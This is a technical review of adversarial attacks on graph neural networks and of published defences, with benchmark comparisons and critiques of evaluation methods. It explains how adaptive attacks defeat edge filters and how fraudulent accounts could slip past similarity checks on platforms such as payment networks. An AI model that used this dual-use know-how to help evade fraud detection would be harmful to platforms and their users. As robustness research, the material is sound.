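GOttack looks at every connected group of five nodes and records which position each node occupies. There are 73 possible positions, called orbits. Orbits 15 and 18 are end points three or four steps from another end of the group. GOttack keeps only the nodes whose two most frequent orbits are these, about 23% of the total, and then scores the remaining edges with Nettack's linear surrogate.

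The pattern is less general than the paper suggests. In Cora, these peripheral nodes make up 24% of the network but received 77% of Nettack's first edges, and in PolBlogs they make up 9% and received 97.5%. In Pubmed, however, they make up 20% and received only 25%. In BlogCatalog, a heterophilous network of bloggers, they make up 3.25% and received 2.5%, so Nettack did not target them disproportionately there.

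GOttack did not clearly beat its rivals either. Alom and colleagues allowed one edge change per target and tested three GNNs on five networks. The overall misclassification rates they report, 52.08% for GOttack and 47.02% for Nettack, are medians. The means of the same 15 results are 45.9% for GOttack, 44.8% for Nettack and 46.3% for SGAttack, which searches only a small part of the graph around the target. PR-BCD did badly in several of these tests, although *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes solvers of its type as much better than greedy ones. A limit of one change suits Nettack because it can then search the surrogate exhaustively, so its greedy method is no disadvantage. The ranking of these methods evidently depends on the test, and Ngo and colleagues have since compared several of them under one protocol.

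GOttack's clearest gain over Nettack was in speed, taking 512 seconds on BlogCatalog compared with Nettack's 917. Like Nettack in its default setting, GOttack requires the complete graph and the training labels. Neither attack needs access to the victim model.

Other methods assume less about the victim model. In *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2023) attack without knowing the model or what it predicts. They distort the target's neighbourhood as much as possible, reasoning that any model pooling over it will become less accurate. They report that their attack was up to 50% more effective on average than earlier techniques. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) addresses graphs whose nodes carry text, where the classifier may be a GNN or a language model that the attacker can reach only through a public interface.

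*PEANUT* presents the attack that needs the least preparation. The attack, PEA, needs no labels, gradients or surrogate model, and it queries the victim model once. The query returns a matrix $Z$ with one row of class scores per node. The attacker calculates the leading eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$, which is roughly the strongest pattern shared by the nodes' outputs, then injects nodes with all-zero features and links them to the real nodes with weights proportional to that eigenvector.

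Nodes with no features can still do harm because they relay information. In the first round of pooling, an injected node collects data from all the real nodes linked to it, and in the second it passes the mixture back to them. For a two-layer linear GNN, the resulting change in the outputs is

$$S_vS_v^\top X\Theta$$

where $S_v$ holds the weights of the new links and $\Theta$ the model's learned weights. *PEANUT* proves which $S_v$ makes this change largest for a given total of squared link weights. The exact answer requires $X\Theta$, which an outsider can't see, so PEA uses $Z$ in its place and accepts a weaker attack.

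However, PEA requires extensive access instead of knowledge of the model. The attacker must see every node's scores, while a website that classifies accounts would normally show users at most the outcome for their own. The links also carry fractional weights, which the attacker may spread thinly over thousands of nodes. Where a link either exists or doesn't, as in a citation network, the attacker would have to round the weights to whole links, and the proof no longer guarantees that the result is the most damaging choice.

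## Do the proposed defences hold?

Most attacks on a GCN add edges between nodes that have little in common, and many defences try to remove those edges or reduce their influence. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defences. In their experiments, the defended model usually kept far more of its accuracy than a plain GCN, but nearly all the attacks they used were designed against an undefended model. When Mujkanovic and colleagues designed new attacks against seven well-known defences, much of the protection disappeared.

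Some defences clean the graph before it reaches the model, some change how the model pools, and others change how it trains.

### Cleaning the graph

Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, then trains an ordinary GCN on the remaining graph. It measures similarity with the Jaccard index, which for two papers is the share of their combined vocabulary that appears in both. Two papers with 20 words each, four of them shared, have a similarity of 4/36, or about 0.11. If they share no words, their similarity is zero and the filter removes the citation between them. The similarity threshold for keeping an edge is usually low. In *TopFeaRe*, Fan, Chen and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.01 and 0.1 when they used this filter as a baseline.

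SVD-GCN ignores the features and looks for edges that do not fit the overall structure of the graph. It uses singular value decomposition, which writes the adjacency matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

$$A=\sum_i \sigma_i\,\mathbf{u}_i\mathbf{v}_i^\top$$

The numbers $\sigma_i$, called singular values, give the strength of each pattern. Large, densely linked groups of nodes tend to produce strong patterns, while a stray edge between two groups contributes mostly to weak ones. SVD-GCN keeps only the strongest patterns (20 to 100 of them in Fan and colleagues' tests) and trains on their sum, which approximates the original graph. Its designers had noticed that Nettack disturbed only the weaker patterns, according to *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024).

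Pro-GNN learns a cleaner graph and a classifier together. It treats the edges as adjustable weights and looks for a graph $S$ and GNN weights $\theta$ that make this sum small:

$$L_{train}(\theta;S)+\alpha\lVert S-A\rVert^2+\beta\lVert S\rVert_1+\gamma\lVert S\rVert_*+\lambda\sum_{i,j}S_{ij}\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2$$

The terms penalise, in order, wrong labels, differences from the original graph, many edges, a complicated structure (measured by the sum of the singular values), and links between nodes with different features. The Greek letters set the weight of each penalty. Pro-GNN therefore combines the ideas behind the other two methods, but it takes much longer to train.

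### Changing the pooling or the training

In each round of pooling inside the neural network, GNNGuard compares a node's current representation with each neighbour's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It drops neighbours with low similarity and weights the rest by their scores. It also smooths these weights from one layer to the next.

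The Soft Median replaces the mean with something closer to a median. An exact median is awkward to train with, because most small changes to the inputs do not affect it. The Soft Median keeps every input but gives less weight to those far from the median:

$$w_v\propto e^{-|x_v-\text{median}|/T}$$

The setting $T$ controls how quickly the weights fall. A very small $T$ gives the median, and a very large one gives the mean.

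The fraudulent account from the earlier example had inputs of 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and −0.2 before the attacker linked it to an account with −2.4. The median of all five is 0.4. The false neighbour is 2.8 away from the median, so with $T=1$ it gets about 2% of the total weight. The pooled score is then about 0.38, compared with −0.16 for the plain mean, so the account is still classified as fraudulent.

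During training, GRAND makes several copies of the data, sets random features to zero in each, and averages the features over neighbourhoods of different sizes. A multilayer perceptron then learns to give the same prediction for every copy. This discourages the model from relying on any single feature or neighbour.

### Why a filter fails once the attacker expects it

Several of these defences filter edges using a property that separated genuine edges from those added by one particular attack, such as Nettack. But Nettack was designed to fool a model that had no filter. An attacker who expects a filter can search only among the edges that it would keep.

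With a threshold of 0.02, Jaccard filtering keeps an edge between two 20-word papers that share a single word, because their similarity is 1/39, or about 0.026. The attacker can no longer connect the target to papers that share no words with it, but in a network of more than 2,000 papers, hundreds of candidates probably remain. The filter may still help if those candidates do less damage, but measuring how much it helps requires an attack restricted to them.

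Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that extra penalties in the training loss have a similar problem, because the attacker can add the same penalties to the attack. The injection attack with a homophily constraint worked in much the same way.

Fraudsters need no mathematics to pass a similarity check. An account that copies an honest user's profile and habits will pass even if its owner doesn't know the check exists. On WeChat Pay, where fraudulent users already closely resembled honest ones, a similarity filter might keep most of the links that disguise the fraudsters.

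### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Before running any experiments, Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences into categories and picked representatives, usually the most cited method in each category. They chose Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, GNNGuard, GRAND, a model with Soft Median pooling, and RGCN, which represents each node as a probability distribution and gives less weight to uncertain features. They left out adversarial training.

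Many of the defences did badly with their published settings. To avoid dismissing any of them unfairly, Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned each one to better resist adaptive attacks without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They tuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

The attacker in their tests knew the data, the model, its weights and the defence. They tested both evasion and poisoning on Cora-ML and Citeseer, using five different splits of the labels. Global attacks could change up to 15% of the edges. For targeted attacks, they chose 120 nodes per split, each with between one and 25 edges, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the node had edges. At every budget they kept the result of the most damaging attack.

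SVD-GCN shows what designing such an attack involves. Nettack wastes its budget on edges that the low-rank approximation removes, and gradients computed through the decomposition are too unstable to follow. So Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the approximation with a simpler formula during the search:

$$\mathrm{LRA}(A+\delta A)\;\approx\;\mathrm{LRA}(A)+\delta A\circ W(A)$$

Here LRA is the low-rank approximation, $\delta A$ contains the attacker's changes, and $W(A)$ weights each possible edge by how well it fits the graph's strongest patterns. The symbol $\circ$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. High-weight edges will mostly survive the cleaning, so the search favours them. The altered graph was then tested against the complete, unmodified defence.

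A first working attack took about three days for SVD-GCN but only half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. Pro-GNN was harder to attack, and the first attempts succeeded only if the defender trained with the same random starting point as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by designing the attack against several copies of the model, each with a different starting point. They also dropped a penalty that was slow to compute from those copies and began the search from an attack that had worked on a GCN.

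#### A score that stops at the perceptron

Accuracy at a single budget can favour one defence over another by luck, so Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised each model's results over a range of budgets. For global attacks they used the relative area under the curve (RAUC):

$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\left(c(b)-a_{MLP}\right)db$$

Here, $c(b)$ is the model's accuracy under the strongest attack with budget $b$, and $a_{MLP}$ is the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron, which ignores the edges. The sum stops at $b_0$, the budget at which the model becomes no better than the perceptron. Beyond that point the owner would do better to use the perceptron, so further losses do not matter. The result is rescaled so that 0% means no better than a perceptron and 100% means perfect accuracy at every budget.

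Suppose the perceptron is 60% accurate. One model's accuracy falls steadily from 80% to 60% as the attacker changes up to 10% of the edges, so its area before rescaling is $\tfrac12\times20\times10=100$. Another's falls steadily from 84% to 60% with only 5% of the edges changed, which gives $\tfrac12\times24\times5=60$. The second model is more accurate on the clean graph but has the lower score.

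For targeted attacks, they used the ordinary area under the curve, because nearly every target was misclassified before the budget ran out.

#### What was left of the protection

These summary scores were on average 40% lower under the adaptive attacks than under attacks designed for a GCN and then tried on the defended model. A defence that scored 50% against the transferred attacks would typically score about 30% against the adaptive ones. The difference was statistically significant in 85% of cases.

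Almost half of the defences did worse than the tuned, undefended GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the Soft Median model kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND's advantage was clearer on Citeseer than on Cora-ML.

SVD-GCN did worst, with accuracy on Cora-ML below 24% once the attacker had changed 2% of the edges. Fan and colleagues later tested it on Cora-ML with Metattack, which was not designed to defeat it. SVD-GCN still labelled 81.64% of nodes correctly when 5% of the edges had changed, and 62.79% when 25% had. Judged by those figures alone, it would seem to offer useful protection.

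The best attacks also differed between defences. Adding links to well-connected nodes worked especially well against SVD-GCN, although attacks on a plain GCN tend to use poorly connected ones. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median model. This makes sense for a defence that limits the influence of unusual new neighbours, because it still depends on the genuine ones. A single set of altered edges is therefore unlikely to test every defence fairly.

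Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defences that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to be more robust, whereas researchers working with images have often found a trade-off between the two.

Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that real attackers rarely know so much, and that attacks designed without knowledge of the defence are also relevant to security. A defence that fails their test might still stop a spammer whose only tool is Nettack. But attacks designed for one defence, particularly Pro-GNN, often worked against others, so an attacker may not need to know which one is in use. Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. Passing it proves little, since SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made for it.

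The study covers only seven of the 49 defences and two small citation networks, with one further attack on a larger graph. An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness. Without a certificate, which proves that no permitted change can alter a prediction, a stronger attack might always lower the estimate further.

### Adversarial training after the leak

Adversarial training, which Mujkanovic and colleagues left out, has the best record in image classification. The owner attacks the model during training and teaches it to label the altered data correctly. For a graph, the aim is to find weights that solve

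$$\min_\theta\;\max_{G'\in B(G)}\;\sum_i \ell\left(f_\theta(G')_i,\,y_i\right)$$

where $B(G)$ contains every graph within the attacker's budget, $y_i$ is the label of node $i$, and $\ell$ is the loss on that node. In practice, the owner alternates between attacking the current model and updating its weights on the graph that results.

Earlier studies of this method let the model train on the clean test nodes, so it could resist evasion by memorising the graph. Gosch and colleagues traced this to self-training, in which an ordinary model first predicts labels for all the unlabelled nodes and a new model then treats these predictions as correct. Because the predictions come from the clean graph, they carry information about it into the new model.

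To separate the effects of self-training and adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues trained GCNs on Cora with either, both or neither. Self-training produced most of the apparent robustness. Adversarial training added only a little, and on its own could make the GCN less robust. They also found that a more flexible model, GPRGNN, kept almost all of its accuracy under severe attack through memorisation. It had learned to match each node's features to its predicted label and ignore the edges.

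They then repeated the exercise in an inductive setting, with no test nodes in the training graph. A GCN has little room to adapt, because it always mixes neighbours in the same fixed way. GPRGNN instead learns how much weight to give to information from each distance:

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=0}^{K}\gamma_k\,\hat A^k H\right)$$

$H$ contains the class scores that a multilayer perceptron calculates from each node's own features. The weight $\gamma_0$ applies to the node's own scores, $\gamma_1$ to the scores after one round of mixing, and so on. These weights can be negative. If $\gamma_0$ is 1 and the others are zero, the model is the perceptron alone.

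In a simplified version of the example, the attacked account has its own score of 0.4 and four neighbours that average −0.3. If the model learns to put 70% of the weight on the account and 30% on the neighbours, the result is $0.28-0.09=0.19$ and the label does not change, whereas equal weighting of all five inputs gave −0.16. Adversarial training can push the model towards safer weights like these, but the model then uses less information from genuine neighbours.

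On inductive Cora-ML, an attack reduced GPRGNN's accuracy about a quarter as much after adversarial training as after standard training. This is better evidence than most defences have, because Gosch and colleagues define robustness by the worst permitted graph for the trained model itself, so the attack is meant to adapt to the defence. GPRGNN also has no filter that would hide useful gradients from the attacker. However, the search for the worst graph is approximate.

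*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) reports that small changes to the edges could be catastrophic for graph transformers, in some cases more so than for ordinary GNNs. This newer type of model uses attention to let nodes exchange information over long distances, instead of only along edges, so one might expect single edges to matter less. It gets information about the edges from extra inputs or adjustments to the attention.

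Those tests were adaptive. The researchers built gradient attacks for five transformer designs by replacing the parts that have no usable gradient with smooth approximations. When they used the same attacks for adversarial training, the transformers became much more robust and could do better than classic GNNs. Flexible models seem well suited to adversarial training, but they don't seem to be a safe choice without it.

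### Newer ways to clean a graph

Adversarial training asks one model to do two jobs, and Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that the jobs conflict. If a share $\lambda$ of the nodes have no altered edges nearby, the training objective splits into

$$\lambda\times(\text{loss on unaffected nodes})+(1-\lambda)\times(\text{loss on affected nodes})$$

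A large attack during training can alter a node's neighbourhood so much that it no longer fits the node's label, and the model then learns from mislabelled examples. Model owners therefore keep the training attacks small, which leaves the model exposed to larger ones. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that accuracy and robustness rise together, but their study included no adversarially trained models, so it does not rule out this trade-off in adversarial training.

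Lee and Park propose a separate purifier, GPR-GAE, that repairs the graph before an ordinary GNN classifies it. They train it to reconstruct the original graph from randomly altered copies, so it does not depend on the patterns of one attack. Earlier purifiers mostly relied on fixed rules, though GOOD-AT trains its edge detectors on examples from a PGD attack on a GCN.

GPR-GAE makes its repairs gradually:

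$$G^{(t+1)}=G^{(t)}+\alpha\left(f(G^{(t)})-G^{(t)}\right)$$

Suppose an edge has a strength of 1, the purifier $f$ estimates that it should be 0.2, and the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5. The strength falls to 0.6, and the purifier makes a new estimate from the partly repaired graph. Lee and Park prove that these steps settle on a stable graph if the purifier always brings nearby graphs closer together, but they do not prove that the stable graph is the clean one.

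They use the inductive setting and report state-of-the-art robustness against changes to the edges. In their abstract, they mention "diverse datasets and attack scenarios" but don't say whether the attacker knew about the purifier. An adaptive attacker would choose edges based on the effect they would still have after all the repair steps, much as Mujkanovic and colleagues chose edges that would survive SVD-GCN.

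Two proposals from 2026 have clearer gaps in their tests. Fan and colleagues presented one of them, TopFeaRe, at USENIX Security, a leading security conference. It scores each edge by the similarity of the two nodes' features and the overlap between their two-step neighbourhoods, weighted 0.7 and 0.3. It then deletes edges, starting with the lowest-scoring, except those protected by a condition borrowed from the theory of stable physical and biological systems.

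*GJDNet* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides each node's representation into several parts and pools the neighbours separately in each, so that a false neighbour may corrupt only some of the parts. It also drops neighbours whose similarity to the node is unusual for that neighbourhood. It labels a node only if the node's representation falls inside a sphere around the average for some class.

Both teams tested their defences on the same version of Cora. The table shows accuracy on the clean graph and after an attack that changed 25% of the edges. Min-Max is the alternating version of the PGD attack.

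| Test | Model | Clean (%) | Attacked (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues, Metattack | GCN | 83.00 | 43.97 | 39.03 |
| Fan and colleagues, Metattack | GCN with TopFeaRe | 83.24 | 75.21 | 8.03 |
| Cui and colleagues, Min-Max | GCN | 83.25 | 73.88 | 9.37 |
| Cui and colleagues, Min-Max | GJDNet | 85.64 | 77.70 | 7.94 |

The two defended models lost almost the same amount, but the attacks on them were very different. Even an undefended GCN lost less than ten points under Min-Max. GJDNet finished 3.82 points ahead of the GCN, but it was already 2.39 points ahead on the clean graph, so its gain in robustness on Cora is small. On Pubmed, an older defence, SimPGCN, did better than GJDNet once the attacker had changed 10% of the edges, and at 25% it led by 77.14% to 68.00%.

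TopFeaRe's gain against Metattack is large, but none of the four attacks it was tested against was adaptive. One of them, Nettack, was a very weak test. Fan and colleagues chose target nodes in Citeseer with more than ten edges and allowed at most five changes to each. Five changes lowered the undefended GCN's accuracy only from 83.44% to 83.00%. Nettack did far more damage in its original tests, where the number of allowed changes grew with the target's degree.

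The Pubmed comparison in *TopFeaRe* also appears to contain a copying error. Three baseline models have identical accuracy at each level of attack from 5% to 25%, and these figures match one model's results on Cora-ML. The reported gains over those baselines on Pubmed are therefore unreliable. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could manipulate the stable state their method depends on, but they do not test such an attack.

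Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet with Min-Max, Nettack and random changes, none of which was adapted to the defence. This is surprising, because Wu and Cui had summarised Mujkanovic and colleagues' results in their 2024 study. In that study, Wu and colleagues complained that researchers designed robust GNNs mainly by intuition and trial and error.

GJDNet can leave a node unlabelled, which could still be useful to a fraud team that can send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. When Min-Max changed 5% of the edges, the model rejected between 45.91% and 77.78% of the affected test nodes, depending on the dataset. These figures don't cover how many unaffected nodes it rejected, which a team with limited staff would also need to know.

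Some robustness studies have no adversary in their main tests. *Attribute-guided Dynamic Prompt Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, by Liang, Bai and Yang, adds a learned correction to each node's features and leaves the trained GNN unchanged. The method uses a gradient attack to produce training examples, but the paper's main comparison adds or deletes edges at random. On Cora with 75% more edges, the correction raised a GCN's accuracy from 72.59% to 74.43%, while GOOD-AT reached 76.32%. These results are relevant to an owner with noisy records, but they are weak evidence of protection against a fraudster, because well-chosen edges do far more harm than random ones.

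### Does it help to read the text?

Accounts, papers and products usually come with text. Most of the studies so far reduced that text to a list of which words appear, but a language model could use the text's meaning. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (Lei, Yi and colleagues, October 2025) compared ordinary GNNs, defended GNNs and models built on large language models on ten datasets, including some from citation networks, social networks and online shops.

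Lei and colleagues also tested evasion attacks that changed 20% of the edges. A language model that they had fine-tuned on each node's text together with its neighbours' text withstood these attacks better than most of the defended GNNs. LLaGA, which instead feeds a language model numerical embeddings of the graph, was more vulnerable. They suggest that models fine-tuned on the text rely on neighbours more cautiously.

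GNNGuard also did much better than expected from its earlier record. It was among the best defences against these attacks when its features came from RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, instead of word counts. Richer features presumably let a similarity check distinguish papers on different subjects even if they share a few words.

This does not overturn the earlier result for GNNGuard. In the main tests, Lei and colleagues designed the attacks against a plain GCN that used word counts, then tried the altered graphs on every other model. The attacker therefore knew nothing about the filter or the features it used. They explored adaptive attacks separately from these rankings.

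Much of the ranking reversed when Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 40% of the test nodes with different text written by a language model. GNNGuard and the fine-tuned language models lost much of their advantage, while a plain GCN and GAT held up comparatively well. Pooling helps here because text from genuine neighbours dilutes the false text. A similarity filter can make matters worse because a node with false text no longer resembles its real neighbours, so the filter may discard them.

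Poisoned text harmed the language models even more. After Lei and colleagues replaced the text of 80% of the training nodes, the fine-tuned model's accuracy on Citeseer fell by 25%, compared with 5% to 10% for most GNNs.

They describe this as a trade-off between resisting attacks on the text and attacks on the structure, meaning the graph's edges. A model is exposed to false data in whichever of the two it relies on. The balance also depends on the data. On Pubmed, where the text predicts the class well, models relied less on the edges and so were harmed less when the edges changed. On two graphs of products from an online shop, the structure mattered more and attacks on it did more damage.

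On a social network, changing text may be easier than adding false links, because spammers can rewrite their own profiles without anyone's consent. A platform that replaced its GNN with a language model to guard against false links could make these text attacks more effective.

Lei and colleagues first tried protecting language models with defences that had worked for GNNs. Adding noise during training and filtering neighbours by similarity each helped against one kind of attack but not both. Their own defence, SFT-auto, fine-tunes a single language model to detect signs of tampering and predict labels. They report that it resisted both kinds of attack better than the other models. However, its detector faces the same difficulty as a Jaccard filter if an attacker can learn which signs it detects.

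The computing power such a model needs may limit where a company could use it. The language models in this study were based on Mistral-7B, which has about seven billion weights, hundreds of thousands of times as many as the GCN for Cora. Lei and colleagues left their largest graphs out of some tests because the methods did not scale to them.

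## How much of the reported fragility survives a fairer test?

For about 80% of the papers in Cora, Chen and colleagues found a single edge that changed the label a GCN assigned. In 2026, Ngo and colleagues tested six optimised attacks, each limited to one change per target, and these misled a GCN on only 26% to 32% of the Cora papers they targeted. A naive attack misled it on 13%. Both results are valid, but the tests differed in what the attacker knew and which papers were attacked.

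A more basic objection applies to both tests. If an attacker replaces most of a node's neighbours, the node's old label may no longer be the best answer, and a model that changes its prediction may be right to do so.

### One protocol for seven attacks

Ngo and colleagues argue that researchers had often tested their attacks in conditions that favoured the attacks. Many had not tuned the victim model's settings, as a company would before using it. Some had used a single split of the labels or had not released their splits. Four of the five researchers who built the benchmark had also designed one of the attacks, GOttack, and they list their own earlier test of it among the inadequate ones.

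The benchmark uses six graphs. Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed are homophilous citation networks, Squirrel and Chameleon are heterophilous networks of links between Wikipedia pages, and the sixth contains 169,343 computer-science papers from arXiv. For each of the first five, the researchers drew five random splits, with 10% of nodes for training, 10% for tuning and 80% for testing. A GCN had 2,187 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate. The researchers used clean data to pick the best combination for each split. They also tuned the attackers' surrogate models.

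They trained models 453,461 times in total and describe these runs as experiments, but 354,501 of them were for tuning. The other 98,960 tested an attack.

Each run used 50 targets that the victim model had labelled correctly: ten with the most edges, ten with the fewest, ten with the largest margins, ten with the smallest, and ten chosen at random. The attacker could make between one and five changes per target, however many edges it had. The table shows the percentage of targets that an undefended GCN mislabelled after one change, without retraining. FGA follows the gradient of a surrogate GCN. The GOttack paper calls SGA "SGAttack".

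| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |

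On the citation networks, the optimised attacks did about equally well, with most differences between them falling within run-to-run variation. The choice of attack mattered a great deal on the Wikipedia networks. Testing a GCN on Squirrel with Nettack alone would suggest that it was almost invulnerable, but PR-BCD made the same kind of model misclassify 70% of the targeted nodes.

Retraining the GCN on the altered graph did not protect it against Nettack, whose success rate on Cora rose slightly, from 29.6% to 33.5%.

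Further changes had less effect than the first two. On Pubmed, Nettack made the GCN misclassify 33.7% of targets with one change, 55.7% with two and 57.5% with three, and the rate then levelled off at 58.7%. This suggests that about 20 of the 50 targets resisted any attack of this size, most likely those with many edges or large margins.

### Well-connected nodes are hard to mislabel

The results by degree support this explanation. On the three citation networks, even models without a defence misclassified an average of only 5% to 28% of high-degree targets, depending on the attack and budget. In another comparison, the three strongest attacks caused models to mislabel 88% of Cora targets with one edge, 61% with five, 31% with ten and 18% with 15. On Citeseer, the rate fell from 84% at one edge to 1% at 15. Ngo and colleagues give no budget for these percentages, so the figures are more useful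 for comparing degrees than as success rates. The decline is also uneven, since the rate on Cora was 47% for targets with 12 edges, with a very large spread.

The original Nettack experiments hid the protection that a high degree gives a node, because the attack's budget grew with the target's degree. Later studies mostly copied how those experiments chose targets, by margin and at random. Adding degree as a criterion lowered the same attacks' success rates by 9.8 points on average. The drop was largest on Pubmed, where Nettack's success rate against a GCN fell from about 58% to 34% when it was allowed one change.

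Ngo and colleagues conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate how fragile GNNs are, especially since nodes in many real networks have far more edges than those in Cora. But their own mix of targets isn't representative either. A fifth of their targets are the best-connected nodes, which are very unusual in Cora. The 26% to 32% is therefore an average over a deliberately varied set of targets, not an estimate of the share of all Cora papers an attacker could get misclassified. A platform worried about newly opened accounts, which have few edges, would learn more from the low-degree results.

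High degree does not always protect a node either. In Squirrel, the average page has about 83 links, yet a single change was often enough to mislead a GCN. The benchmark does not isolate the reason.

### Why one edge succeeded less often than before

Several differences could explain the drop from about 80% in the exhaustive test to about 30% in the benchmark. No experiment separates their effects, so the explanations below are partly inference.

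The choice of targets explains some of the gap. Without the degree criterion, the six optimised attacks would have misled the GCN on about 36% to 43% of Cora targets, which still leaves a gap of roughly 40 points. Chen and colleagues also counted predictions that were already wrong, which may have been easier to change, whereas the benchmark used only correct ones.

Tuning probably explains none of the gap on Cora, because tuned models on Cora and Citeseer were generally more vulnerable than models with fixed settings. On Pubmed, tuning sometimes made models more robust. Across the benchmark, it changed an attack's success by 5.19 points on average and by up to 19 points.

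The attacker's limited knowledge is probably the main cause of the gap between the two tests. The exhaustive test counted a success if any possible edge change worked on the victim model. In the benchmark, the attacker had one attempt, with an edge change chosen using a surrogate model. The best edge for the surrogate often failed on the victim, even if another edge would have worked. The search was unlikely to be the weakness, at least for Nettack, which can score every edge its degree test allows when the budget is one.

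One result seems to count against this explanation. Ngo and colleagues also let PR-BCD attack two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, directly instead of through a surrogate, and found only marginal differences. With one edge changed on Cora, the direct attack on RobustGCN did worse than the surrogate attack, at 27.7% compared with 32.4%. The lower figure is probably due to a poor search, because an attacker who can see the real model could always reuse the edge that the surrogate suggested.

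The exhaustive search therefore shows for how many nodes changing one edge causes a misclassification, and the benchmark shows how often an outsider with the graph and the training labels finds such an edge on the first attempt. Most payment fraudsters know less than this outsider.

### A naive attack that beats the optimised ones

The naive baseline, L¹D-RND, uses no surrogate or gradients. For each change, it tosses a coin to decide whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the best-connected node in the sample. To remove one, it samples the target's neighbours and removes the edge to the one with the highest influence score. A neighbour's score is the sum of the sizes of its own features and those of the nodes around it.

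This attack was the weakest against undefended models of the citation networks, but against defended models it had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. The contrast is clearest for GRAND, the defence that trains a model on randomly altered copies of the data. The table shows the percentage of Cora targets mislabelled without retraining.

| Model | Attack | 1 change | 3 changes | 5 changes |
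|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Nettack | 29.6 | 56.8 | 63.7 |
| GCN | Naive baseline | 13.2 | 29.2 | 32.1 |
| GRAND | Nettack | 12.7 | 39.9 | 51.7 |
| GRAND | Naive baseline | 34.1 | 71.1 | 72.0 |

GRAND seems to offer useful protection against Nettack, but it was more than twice as vulnerable as an ordinary GCN to the naive baseline. Ngo and colleagues still rank it second among the defences because its average vulnerability over all seven attacks is low. A classifier's owner should care more about its vulnerability to the most damaging attack, since an attacker can choose the method that works best, and the naive baseline needs very little computing power.

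They suggest that the baseline may succeed because links to well-connected nodes disrupt message passing, and because the defences are designed to handle the kinds of edges that optimised attacks choose. When they tested the two halves of the method separately, adding edges was often enough on its own. Mujkanovic and colleagues likewise found that SVD-GCN was weak against links to well-connected nodes. A low success rate for six sophisticated attacks is therefore poor evidence that a defended model is safe.

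### What GNNGuard's five per cent means

On average, GNNGuard was the benchmark's best defence on the citation networks. With one change per target, the seven attacks made it misclassify an average of 5.01% of targets without retraining and 5.92% with retraining. With five changes, the rate was 17.61%, averaged over both settings. These results look hard to reconcile with the earlier adaptive study, in which GNNGuard lost much of its apparent protection.

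The two studies tested different attackers. The benchmark's attackers chose edges to fool a GCN or a similar surrogate. These edges tend to join dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard is designed to filter out such edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues designed their attacks to get past this filter. Ngo and colleagues left such attacks out, arguing that in practice neither side knows the other's model or strategy, and they did not even run their direct version of PR-BCD against GNNGuard. Their five per cent is therefore a reasonable estimate for an attacker who doesn't know that the filter exists, but it isn't evidence that the filter would stop an attacker who does.

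On Chameleon, GNNGuard mislabelled no targets under any attack at any budget. It achieved this by deleting every edge, which left a classifier that ignores the graph. Linked pages in a heterophilous network tend to be dissimilar, so the filter treated all the real links as suspicious.

The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already labels correctly, so a defence that made the model mislabel most nodes could still score well on the few it got right. The relative area score that Mujkanovic and colleagues used avoids this problem because it counts only accuracy above that of a multilayer perceptron.

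The results on Squirrel need similar caution. GNNGuard's misclassification rate there was 35.73% under four of the attacks, whether they changed one edge or five and whether or not the model was retrained. For six of the seven attacks, the result was the same at every budget. If the number of changes makes no difference, the errors probably come from something other than the attack.

RUNG, a defence that reduces the influence of neighbours with very different features, did best overall on the two heterophilous graphs. Most attacks that made one change to the graph misled it on about 2% of targets or fewer, but the rates ranged from about 6% to 21% when it was retrained on the altered graph. RUNG was also among the slowest defences, taking more than an hour on average to train on Pubmed.

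### Which attacks work on a larger graph?

On the graph of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven attacks finished within the 120-hour limit: PR-BCD, SGA and the naive baseline. FGA and PGD ran out of memory. SGA was the most effective, misleading a GCN on 37% of targets with one change and 59% with five.

GraphSAGE had been the most resistant undefended model on the small citation networks, but it did worse on this larger graph, mislabelling 71% of targets after five changes. Rankings from small graphs may therefore not carry over to larger ones. The results on the larger graph are less certain, though, because they come from only one split.

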